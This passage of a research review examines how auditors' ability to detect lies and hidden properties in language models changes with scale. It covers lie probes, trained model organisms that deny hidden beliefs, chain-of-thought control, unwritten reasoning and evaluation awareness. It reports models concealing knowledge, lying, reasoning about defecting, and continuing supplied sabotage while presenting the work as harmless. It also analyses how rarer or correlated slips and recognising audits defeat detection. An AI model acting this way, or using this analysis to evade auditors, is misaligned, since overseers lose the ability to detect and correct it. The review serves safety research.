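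An undetected lie wins about 73 per cent of comparisons and a detected lie about 12 per cent. The researchers train a reward model on the outcomes, then train the target to score well on it. The target can therefore score higher by learning to lie in ways the probe does not detect.

With a probe set to catch 99 per cent of lies in the training data, the share of the trained model's replies that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 14 per cent at 405 billion. The trend for Qwen was similar but noisier. The trend was less reliable when the probe was set to catch fewer lies, and for Qwen it was not statistically significant at settings of 70 per cent or below.

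The fall from 34 to 14 per cent is in the share of all replies that are undetected lies, which depends on how often the model lies as well as on the probe's miss rate. A model that lies in 40 per cent of its replies and has half of those lies detected has the same undetected share, 20 per cent, as a model that lies in 20 per cent of its replies and is never detected. In these experiments the larger models lied less often even before the training that rewarded undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this difference and the reward model's preference for undetected lies had effects of roughly similar size on the final result. At some settings the reward models for larger targets favoured undetected lies more strongly, but the targets' lower starting rate of lying compensated. The 405-billion-parameter result comes from a single training run.

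The probes worked well only when their training data resembled the replies they were classifying. At high settings, a probe trained on prewritten replies flagged more than half of the honest replies that an 8-billion-parameter model produced. Probes trained on a different dataset transferred fairly well to Llama, but on Qwen they flagged over 30 per cent of honest replies when set to catch 90 per cent of lies. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden property has no matching examples to train on. The near-perfect AUROC figures are therefore likely to overstate how well a probe would work in a real audit, whatever the model's size.

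### Hidden knowledge and unrelated stories

Ashok and colleagues studied a different kind of concealment, in which models withhold what they know about a topic, such as athletes or wars, unless the user gives a password. The researchers prompted some models to do this and trained others to do it with one of three methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

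The researchers assumed that a real auditor would not know which topic to ask about, so they had the targets write short stories on unrelated themes. They then trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to distinguish honest models' stories from concealing models' stories. The detector's only input is the story text, without the targets' activations or reasoning.

The test had an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the detector was trained and tested on the same target model. In the hard version, it was trained on other models that concealed other topics. The first targets were three models of roughly 8 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 12B. The detector identified trained concealment with over 95 per cent accuracy even in the hard version. For prompted concealment, it reached at most 73 per cent in the easy version and usually did no better than guessing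 in the hard version.

Ten computer science students also tried to spot the concealing models after studying labelled examples. They were right 64 per cent of the time for prompted concealment and 70 per cent for the DPO-trained model. In the prompted case, their agreement with one another was only slightly above chance.

Ashok and colleagues measured the effect of size by using the easy version on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The detector identified DPO-trained concealment reliably at every size, but its accuracy on prompted concealment declined as the models grew. They also tested prompted concealment in Llama 3 70B and in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5. On all four, the detector gave the same label to every story. Half of the stories came from honest models, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. Replacing the 1-billion-parameter detector with an 8-billion or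 70-billion-parameter one made no difference.

The study provides limited evidence for its conclusion that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. Accuracy on prompted concealment was already low, so it had little room to fall. A detector that gives everything the same label has learned no distinction. This may be because the stories contain no trace of concealment, or because training failed to find one. Larger detectors also failed, which makes a lack of detector capacity a somewhat less likely explanation but doesn't rule out other problems. Four results of 50 per cent also can't show whether GPT-5 conceals better than Llama 3 70B.

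Larger models may leave fewer accidental traces because they follow instructions more precisely, which would not necessarily make them better at deceiving an auditor. The prompt tells the target to avoid one topic, and the stories are about other things. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would write the same stories it would have written without it, so the detector would find nothing. Smaller models may let the instruction affect their unrelated writing. The prompt also tells the target to refuse or change the subject when someone asks about the topic, so the right question could still expose a larger model.

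The good results for trained concealment have a similar problem, because training made the targets less fluent and more repetitive. Their outputs contained an average of 228 different three-word sequences, against 314 for the models with prompted concealment. The detector could have reached its near-perfect accuracy by recognising this damage. The result shows that these training methods leave detectable traces at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but it gives little reason to expect such traces in a model that acquired a hidden property without losing fluency.

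### Why the trends differ

Four Qwen3 models appear in both 2026 studies, so the results can be compared more closely. Cooney and colleagues' detectors scored higher on the 32-billion-parameter model than on the 4-billion one, though both probes scored highest on the 14-billion one.

| Qwen3 model | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
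| 8B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 14B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 32B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Over the same range of model sizes, Ashok and colleagues found that prompted concealment became harder to detect from stories. An obvious explanation is that their detector reads only finished text, while the other detectors can use activations, reasoning or answer probabilities.

A detector's access to the model makes a large difference. Cooney and colleagues' appendix has results for four models that write no chain of thought, including one with no score on the capability index. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, saw only these models' answers and scored between 0.52 and 0.60. It presumably knew most of the trivia and could see that an answer was wrong, but it had no good way to tell a lie from a mistake. The two probes, which read activations, scored between 0.70 and 0.84 on the same models,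 so the activations contained information about lying that the answers did not reveal.

The experiments also differ in whether the target has lied. In Varied Deception, each lying example contains a false answer to a question that the target can answer correctly. In the story test, the target asserts nothing about its hidden topic. When Ashok and colleagues tried the method of asking unrelated yes-or-no questions, their targets had not just lied. Their classifier, trained on other models, wrongly identified the ordinary Llama 3 70B as a concealer. Cooney and colleagues' version, trained separately for each target and applied right after a lie, scored 0.84 on Llama 3.3 70B.

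The two trends are therefore compatible. As models become more capable, lies may become easier to detect from the accompanying activations or reasoning, while text on unrelated subjects reveals less about what the model has been told to withhold. An audit needs to find the hidden property as well as recognise a lie about it, so better lie detection will help most when the auditor already has a good idea of what to ask.

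### Hidden beliefs trained into 27-billion-parameter models

Neither of these prompted trends shows what would happen if a model lied about a belief it had acquired in training. Cooney and colleagues tested this case at only one model size. They avoided existing model organisms because they found little evidence that most of these models believe anything contrary to what they say. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of them, also describes itself unreliably. Without being trained to, it falsely confessed to four AuditBench behaviours on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models with 27 billion parameters did so on at most 2.5 per cent.

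The researchers therefore used those two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to make 13 new model organisms with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Models of one kind treat the user as female. They use feminine forms when translating the user's sentence about going to the bakery into French, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Models of another kind underperform on maths questions in English but perform at full ability in other languages. Others invent citations about AI safety or subtly promote themselves.

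To make each organism, the researchers first wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained the model on the results with the prompt removed. They then asked each organism directly about its hidden behaviour and added control questions that it should answer honestly. For example, they also asked the organism that believes the user is female whether it knows the user's age.

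The table compares median results on these organisms with median results on prompted lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These drops of 16 to 35 points in balanced accuracy are larger than the 5 to 12 points the same detectors gained between the lowest and highest capability bands. If these drops are typical, how a model came to lie affects these detectors more than its position on the capability index does. Part of the drop comes from poorly placed thresholds, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less than balanced accuracy for all three detectors.

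The researchers also used the original prompts about the user's gender to produce the same behaviour in Qwen 3.5 27B without changing its weights. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51. Both failed on this kind of lie even when a prompt produced it, so training is not the only cause of their failures. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained gender organisms is better evidence that training itself made the lies harder to detect.

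The judge remained much stronger, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the design of the experiment favoured it. To confirm that an organism held its hidden belief, the researchers looked for the belief in its chain of thought and discarded answers where it did not clearly appear. The judge then read the same kind of reasoning. The result shows that a judge can often catch a trained lie when the reasoning reveals it, but not how often a model with a hidden belief would reveal it in its reasoning.

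### Where scaling data are missing

The table below summarises the direction of the measured trends. A plus sign means detection improves with size or capability, and a minus sign means it gets worse. Text-only detection has two columns because a chain of thought gives the auditor far more information than a finished answer or story. The first of these columns also includes the unrelated-questions classifier, which needs answer probabilities.

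| Source of the concealment | White-box | Text-only, with chain of thought or answer probabilities | Text-only, finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt to lie or withhold knowledge | + | + | −, from low accuracy |
| Training to withhold knowledge, with loss of fluency | No data | No data | Flat, near-perfect |
| Training that rewards undetected lies | +, partly because larger models lie less | No data | No data |
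| Training to hold a hidden belief and deny it | 27B only, no trend | 27B only, no trend | No data |

The models in the bottom row are closest to those an audit is meant to catch, but that row has no trend in any column. The plus signs in the top row can fill this gap only if detection of trained lies improves with capability in the same way as detection of prompted ones, which Cooney and colleagues treat as an open question. The 27-billion-parameter results make this assumption risky, since two of the four detectors that improved on prompted lies were close to guessing on trained ones, and a detector that stays near 0.5 at every size has no useful trend to extrapolate.

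AuditBench does not show how detection rates change with model size, because its main audit results cover only one base model. Shenoy and colleagues tested their tool on three sizes of Qwen3, but the tool trains a model to report behaviours it has learned, which is a different kind of audit from applying a detector to a model that actively denies them.

Researchers could repeat Cooney and colleagues' method at other model sizes, since it needs only a system prompt, some generated questions and ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping the strength of the concealment constant would be harder. One of the planned organisms on Qwen 3.5 27B did not lie consistently enough to use. The gender organisms' belief carried over to new tasks in 60 per cent of cases on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78 per cent on Qwen 3.6 27B, although the two models are closely related and the same size. The differences could easily be greater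 between a 2-billion-parameter model and one with several hundred billion.

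## How a model's ability to conceal changes with scale

No single test measures concealment ability, so researchers can't plot it against model size as they can a detection rate, but they can measure some of the skills it requires. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* does this for scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues a goal its developer did not intend. It tests whether a model can work out and use facts about its own situation, and whether it can reason about getting around oversight. According to the paper, a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, so low scores are evidence of safety. Passing the tests doesn't show that a model will scheme.

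Six skills matter in an audit.

| Skill | What the auditor may find if the model lacks it |
|---|---|
| Knowing what to hide | The model mentions the property freely |
| Recognising an audit | The model behaves in the test as it does in real use |
| Answering many questions consistently | One answer in a long series gives the property away |
| Keeping the same story across copies | Separate conversations contradict each other |
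| Controlling the written reasoning | The chain of thought mentions the property |
| Reasoning without writing | The model must write out its plan to carry it out |

An audit doesn't always test all six skills. The last two don't matter when the auditor can't read the chain of thought. They also partly replace each other, since a model that can plan an answer without writing has no written plan to censor. Recognising an audit matters less for a model that always hides its property. An improvement in one skill may therefore sharply reduce one auditor's detection rate and leave another's unchanged.

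### Knowing what to hide

To hide a property on purpose, a model needs accurate information about itself and some idea of what the auditor knows and would object to. The second requirement resembles theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe and want. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion and deception, Jones and Bergen (2024) suggest that this ability may help a model change people's beliefs. They reported that language models had partial but increasing success on tests of it.

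Better self-knowledge can also help the auditor, because a model must be aware of a habit to confess to it, just as it must be to plan to conceal it. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, gave the personal view in May 2026 that auditors today can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it, for example by using white-box tools or prefilling. If larger models know more about themselves, detection rates could therefore rise or fall.

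### How slips add up over many questions

An auditor who asks many questions needs only one revealing answer. Call such an answer a slip, and let p be the chance of a slip on any one question. If slips are independent, the model gets through n questions without one with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

P(at least one slip) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model slips on 1 question in 100 and the auditor asks 200. The chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent. If a more capable model slips on only 1 question in 1,000, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and the auditor must ask about 2,000 questions to bring it back to 87 per cent.

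| Chance of a slip per question | At least one slip in 200 questions | Questions needed for an 87% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | about 40 |
| 1% | 87% | about 200 |
| 0.5% | 63% | about 400 |
| 0.1% | 18% | about 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 2% | about 20,000 |

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of n and p, so each time the slip rate falls tenfold, the auditor needs ten times as many questions to get the same result.

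The table also shows how tests on small models could mislead researchers. A fivefold fall in the slip rate, from 5 to 1 per cent, lowers the success rate of a 200-question audit by only 13 percentage points. A further tenfold fall, to 0.1 per cent, lowers it by another 69 points. Researchers who tested only models with high slip rates would see detection close to 100 per cent at every size and have no warning of the drop.

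After the stronger training, the AuditBench models confessed at rates of 1 to 2 per cent, just above the point where the values in the table begin to fall steeply. Those models are all the same size, so their rates don't show how confession changes with scale. The text classifier's failure on larger models weakly suggests that slips become rarer with size, but the classifier was applied to stories rather than answers to an auditor's questions.

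The formula gives the chance that a slip occurs, but the auditor must also notice it. If an auditor notices only half of all slips, the effective slip rate falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and the chance of catching at least one slip over 200 questions falls from 87 to 63 per cent. The tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench suggests that the loss from unnoticed slips could be large.

Asking more questions also produces more false alarms. If 1 answer in 10,000 from an honest model looks like a slip, an audit of 200 questions would raise a false alarm on 2 per cent of honest models, and an audit of 2,000 questions on 18 per cent. The auditor could follow up each suspicious answer or require several before reaching a verdict, but requiring several would let more concealing models through.

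### When slips are correlated

The calculation assumes that each question is an independent chance to catch the model, but in practice many questions resemble one another. Suppose the auditor's 200 questions are 20 different questions, each in ten wordings, and a model that gets through one wording without slipping gets through all ten. The auditor then has only 20 independent chances. With a slip rate of 1 per cent, the chance of exposing the model is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 per cent, about the same as with 200 independent questions and a slip rate of 0.1 per cent.

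Recognising an audit can have a worse effect, because it influences every answer in the audit at once. A model might recognise four audits in five and never slip in those, but slip on 5 per cent of questions in the rest. Its average slip rate is still 1 per cent, but 200 questions will almost always expose it in the audits it fails to recognise and never in the others, so the overall detection rate is 20 per cent. Asking 2,000 questions would leave the rate at 20 per cent, because 200 are already enough to expose the model when it fails to recognise the audit, and it never slips when it does.

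An average confession rate is therefore not enough to predict what a longer audit would find. Researchers would also need to report whether the slips are spread evenly or come from a few models, topics or conversations. If they are concentrated, an auditor gains more from varying the topic, tool and setting than from asking more similar questions.

A model's slips might become more correlated as its capability increases. A weaker model may be inconsistent in following an instruction to keep a secret, so that each question has some chance of revealing the secret. A stronger model may follow the same instruction reliably and slip only in situations the instruction doesn't cover. This is a conjecture, but researchers could check it by comparing how slips cluster in models of different sizes.

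### Keeping the same story across copies

An auditor can also question several copies of a model separately and compare their answers. The copies have the same weights, but none has access to the others' answers unless they share a memory or can exchange messages.

The comparison works best when a cover story requires invented details. If two copies must each invent three details, and pick each one at random from five equally plausible options, the chance that they agree on all three is (1/5)^3, or 0.8 per cent, so they will almost certainly contradict each other.

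Copies of one model, however, are unlikely to choose that independently. Because they have the same weights, they will often invent the same detail without communicating. If they agree on each detail 95 per cent of the time, they will agree on all three 86 per cent of the time. If the auditor asks for 20 details, the chance of complete agreement falls to 36 per cent, but copies that agree on each detail 99 per cent of the time would still have an 82 per cent chance of agreeing on all of them.

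The same similarity makes it less useful to question more copies. Ten copies that each answer 20 questions give the auditor 200 answers, but if the model tends to slip on particular questions, every copy will slip on the same ones and answer the rest safely. Contradictions are also imperfect evidence because honest models sometimes invent details, so an auditor would have to compare the model's rate of contradictions with that of an honest model of similar capability.

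There is little evidence on how well copies of a model coordinate. One observation comes from Bronson Schoen, who reads models' chains of thought for the research organisation Apollo Research. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese-language article about a podcast interview with Schoen, describes a model that had come to use "Myself", capitalised, for the copy that was running. In a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other, the model reasoned that Myself could defect because "we" would disappear after collecting the reward.

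A model that coordinates with its copies would need to distinguish itself from them, and this one apparently could. But it was reasoning about betrayal rather than coordination, and one second-hand anecdote can't establish a trend. Researchers could measure coordination directly with a fairly simple test: ask many copies of a model organism for the same invented details, count how often they agree, and repeat at other model sizes.

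### Controlling what the written reasoning shows

Researchers have much better data on whether models can control their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) summarises a study of 13 reasoning models by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues. They built a test called CoT-Control, which has over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established test of science, general knowledge, programming or tool use with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to reason in lowercase, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

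The scores ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent. In an example from the study, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the model must reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions of this kind only 5 per cent of the time. The models usually understood the instructions. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it.

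A model with a low control score may still obey the instruction in most sentences, because occasional slips add up across sentences just as they do across questions. Suppose a single breach in the chain of thought counts as failure, and breaches in different sentences are independent. A model that obeys the instruction in 98 per cent of sentences will then complete a 100-sentence chain of thought without a breach only 13 per cent of the time. If it improves to 99.8 per cent, its score rises to 82 per cent. Control scores could therefore stay low across several generations of models and then rise quickly, even if control of each sentence improved steadily.

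The March study measured the effects of size, reasoning length and training separately. In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat better control, but the gains shrank as size increased. Control fell when models reasoned for longer and during *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model dropped by more than a factor of ten while it trained on maths problems.

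These effects can cancel out or reverse the effect of size when a company releases a new model. In a discussion of the study, one of the researchers noted that recent Claude models had less control than earlier ones. The researcher's possible explanations were that the newer models had more reinforcement learning and that Anthropic trained some earlier models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, in ways that directly shaped their chains of thought.

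Training can also raise control. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned models to follow instructions about their reasoning, then tested them on CoT-Control. The average score rose by 5.9 percentage points, or 5.0 when METR excluded an instruction that closely resembled one in the training. METR cautioned that the training and test instructions have a similar structure and that the effect on longer, multi-step tasks is unclear. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) also identifies limitations in the existing tests of control, although its experiments don't establish that models deliberately evade monitors. The low scores of March 2026 may therefore partly reflect models' limited practice at this task, and a score measured without such training could underestimate what a model of the same size can learn to do.

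By November, OpenAI had evidence that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how several stages of a model's development affect *monitorability*, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI used control over the chain of thought and the ability to reason without writing as indirect measures of monitorability. It found that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control.

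*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes how control over the chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning in models of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in the autumn of 2026. Other models also gained control when researchers trained them on the reasoning of a model that had good control. Companies often train new models partly on text from older ones, so this skill could spread between generations without anyone intending it.

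The March and November results on reinforcement learning are opposite but compatible. The large drop in March occurred in a small model trained only on maths, which may have given it no reason to keep following instructions about style. A leading company's reinforcement learning probably covers many more kinds of task, some of which may reward careful instruction-following. *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. The effect evidently depends on the content of the training, so knowing the amount of training compute isn't enough to predict it.

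UK AISI tested newer models and found that their control over their reasoning was improving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported the detailed results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This is what one would expect if each passage carries some risk of a slip.

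Nine months after the OLMo result in March, the newest models had more control than earlier ones. Anyone extrapolating from that result would have expected control to keep falling as companies did more reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning without writing

A model that can reason internally has less need to control what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a chain of thought may be informative. On a hard task, the model may be unable to solve the problem without writing out intermediate steps. On an easier task, it may write them out only from habit. An auditor can rely on the first reason as long as the task is too hard for the model to do internally, but the second can disappear whenever training changes the habit.

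Researchers measure the boundary between these cases by finding the hardest problems a model can solve without written working. They express difficulty as the estimated time a person would need. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the UK AISI report, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model the institute had tested before could manage only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

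*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, used a broader set of tasks and reached a similar result. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The paper estimates that Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and plausibly between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, leaving few hard enough to show where it begins to fail. UK AISI's earlier estimate, from maths alone, was 30 minutes.

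A few months before, the same researchers had made a forecast by fitting a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026. Their median prediction was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably passed 7 minutes about two years early and may already have reached 30. So the trend badly underestimated how good the next major model would be at a skill that matters for concealment.

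OpenAI's November study helps to explain the improvement. It found that models reason better without writing when their *perplexity* is lower after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each token of a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × the sum of ln P(actual token)]

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence from several sources and found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the unwritten reasoning of the models that companies build from it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. If a model gives every token that actually comes next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options.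 Companies lower perplexity by using more data, parameters and compute, so this result connects unwritten reasoning to scale more directly than anything in the research on control does.

OpenAI says that some changes in architecture have the same effect. An ordinary language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it writes each token, which limits how much reasoning it can do between tokens. A *looped transformer* runs some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more. draganover cites a press report that Astra has this design. If the report is right, part of Astra's jump came from a design change that a trend in parameters or perplexity would not include.

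A smaller model that reasons for longer can match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and *Monitoring monitorability* found that the smaller model is easier to monitor. A projection that measures scale by capability would treat two such models as equivalent, even though the reasoning of one may reveal more than that of the other.

It is less clear how much harder these advances make it to find a hidden property. Denying knowledge of the user's gender takes very little reasoning, and even quite old models might do it without writing out any reasoning, but a long plan to sabotage a project could take a person far more than 40 minutes to think through. UK AISI considers monitoring still useful when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires extended reasoning. OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, supports this view. OpenAI saw no evidence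 that Astra hid a second line of reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which would have let it conceal longer plans.

Maths problems are also an imperfect substitute for deception. They have definite answers and resemble material that models practise on in training, whereas planning a lie requires keeping track of what the auditor knows. A model might be better or worse at doing that internally than at solving equations. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

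### What models do without being told

Most of the evidence on control comes from tests in which researchers tell the model what to leave out. These tests measure a model's ability to conceal but provide little information about its effort to conceal. UK AISI limited its finding on omitted content to models given explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

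OpenAI drew the same distinction for Astra. In the system card, it acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests that instructed the models to do so. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Models can therefore become better at concealing misbehaviour while engaging in less of it.

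Telling a model that it is being watched is a milder intervention than telling it to hide something, and in the March study it raised control scores by at most four percentage points, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In later tests, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored, 凤凰网科技 reported. That leaves an auditor less to read, whether or not the model is trying to hide anything.

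A chain of thought can also become less informative as a side effect of harmless training. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* describes models trained on maths reasoning rewritten in the style of different personas, with nothing in the training about concealment or monitors. Afterwards, the models followed other instructions about their reasoning more readily, and their chains of thought revealed less to a monitor. An auditor who saw only the lower detection rate might wrongly attribute it to deception.

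Models recognise tests without prompting, and more capable ones tend to do so more often. In one UK AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic's own audit looked for a stronger effect by reading the model's internal activations. In 43 per cent of transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an auditor can't tell whether the model was hiding something or being more careful.

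The closest evidence to unprompted concealment comes from tests in which UK AISI gave models a record of earlier sabotage to continue from. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. When it continued, it frequently reasoned about the sabotage in its chain of thought but presented the work to the user as harmless. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were the two newest models in the comparison, but Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage. Because the researchers supplied the earlier sabotage in every case, these rates don't measure how often a model would start to conceal something on its own.

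## How the auditor's tools change with scale

An auditor's ability to find hidden properties can improve in three ways, each at its own rate. The activations of larger targets may be easier to read, the auditor may run on a stronger AI model, or the auditor may use more computation on each target. More readable activations require no extra work from the auditor, but they help only an auditor who has access to them. A stronger auditing model helps only if it is better at finding hidden properties, and the value of extra computation depends on how much evidence there is to examine.

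### Whether larger models are easier to read

A model that predicts text well has to keep track of what is true and whether a speaker is being honest. Larger models may do this more accurately, which could make honest statements and lies easier to tell apart in their activations. Lie detectors work better on more capable models, which fits this hypothesis but could also have other causes, such as clearer lies.

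*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) provides a harder test, in which probes must detect sabotage by AI agents. The researchers first assembled FIBS, a training set of about 163,000 transcripts of honest and dishonest statements. In a typical dishonest example, an assistant gives a false answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. The transcript itself shows that the assistant lied, so the researchers could use the same labelled examples for every target model.

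Four kinds of probe were trained, which differ in *capacity* (the number of adjustable parameters) and *span* (how much of the target's activity the probe reads at once). All four use activations from six of the target's layers.

| Probe | What it reads | Parameters, for Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | The last token, one layer at a time | 25,000 |
| MLPEnsemble, a set of small neural networks | The last token, one layer at a time | 6.3 million |
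| EFC, which uses averages and correlations | All tokens of the last exchange, all six layers together | 3.2 million |
| Axial, a small transformer | All tokens of the last exchange, all six layers together | 7.3 million |

The nine targets were five Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, three Nemotron-3 models with 30 to 550 billion, and Kimi K3. Each target worked as an agent on ordinary tasks from the SHADE-Arena test. In half of the runs, the researchers also instructed the target to do a hidden side task. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The difference between the probe's scores for the two answers showed how suspicious the step was.

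Almost every probe improved with model size in both families, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.987. Results on larger models were also less sensitive to details of the test. Changing the wording of the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. Leaving the agent's earlier reasoning in the transcript lowered every probe's AUROC by at least 0.13 on the smallest Nemotron model, and reduced some to chance, but changed it by less than 0.02 on the largest.

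These results support the hypothesis, but they give little evidence about the rate of improvement beyond the largest targets. The clearest gap is between the smallest model in each family and the rest, and an AUROC of 0.98 leaves little room for improvement. The targets were also prompted to conceal, so the trend does not cover properties that a model acquired in training.

The measure of scale matters here too. In another test, the researchers used a hint to push models into giving answers they did not believe, and probes did worst on Qwen3.5 2B and Nemotron-3 Nano. Nano has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Its result fits the trend on a chart of active parameters, but would look like an unexplained failure among much larger models on a chart of total parameters.

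### What a better probe adds

Some of the auditor's improvement comes from the probe and its training data, regardless of the target model's size. The FIBS probes got better at detecting sabotage as their training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off.

A more elaborate probe helped less consistently. On transcripts like those in its training data, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998, against an average of 0.925 for the single-layer linear probes. Most of that advantage disappeared on the sabotage test, where the four designs scored within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger targets. The exception was Kimi K3, on which the axial and EFC probes both scored 0.98, the MLPEnsemble 0.94 and the LinearEnsemble 0.89. The EFC probe has half as many parameters as the MLPEnsemble but scored higher, so a wider span seems to have mattered more than capacity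 on this target.

A probe with more capacity can even perform worse. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared several probes on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Across four kinds of lie, a probe that could use interactions between activations had an average AUROC of 0.42 and ordinary logistic regression had 0.47, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Probes trained on examples from the test sets averaged 0.93, so the activations did contain usable information. The original probes had learned the wrong signal from their training data, and greater capacity did not correct that.

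Different kinds of deception may need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B with the Apollo probe's method, using factual statements and paired honest and deceptive instructions. They varied the instructions, facts, layer and tokens across 2,000 probes. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and the layer only 2.7 per cent. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

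| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The best single probe gained 0.032 over the standard one, and the matched probes gained 0.108. The larger figure is an optimistic estimate because the researchers chose each matched probe after seeing its results on the same dataset, so some may have scored best by luck. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that an auditor who knows the kind of deception in advance could achieve much of this gain, but an auditor looking for an unknown property lacks that knowledge.

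Natarajan and colleagues repeated the analysis of variation on Llama 3.3 70B, where the instructions explained 71.0 per cent of the variation. They did not repeat the comparison of matched and single probes, so it is unclear whether one probe covers more kinds of lie on a larger model. The FIBS results suggest that training one probe on many kinds of lie is another solution.

### Better probes on the same hidden goals

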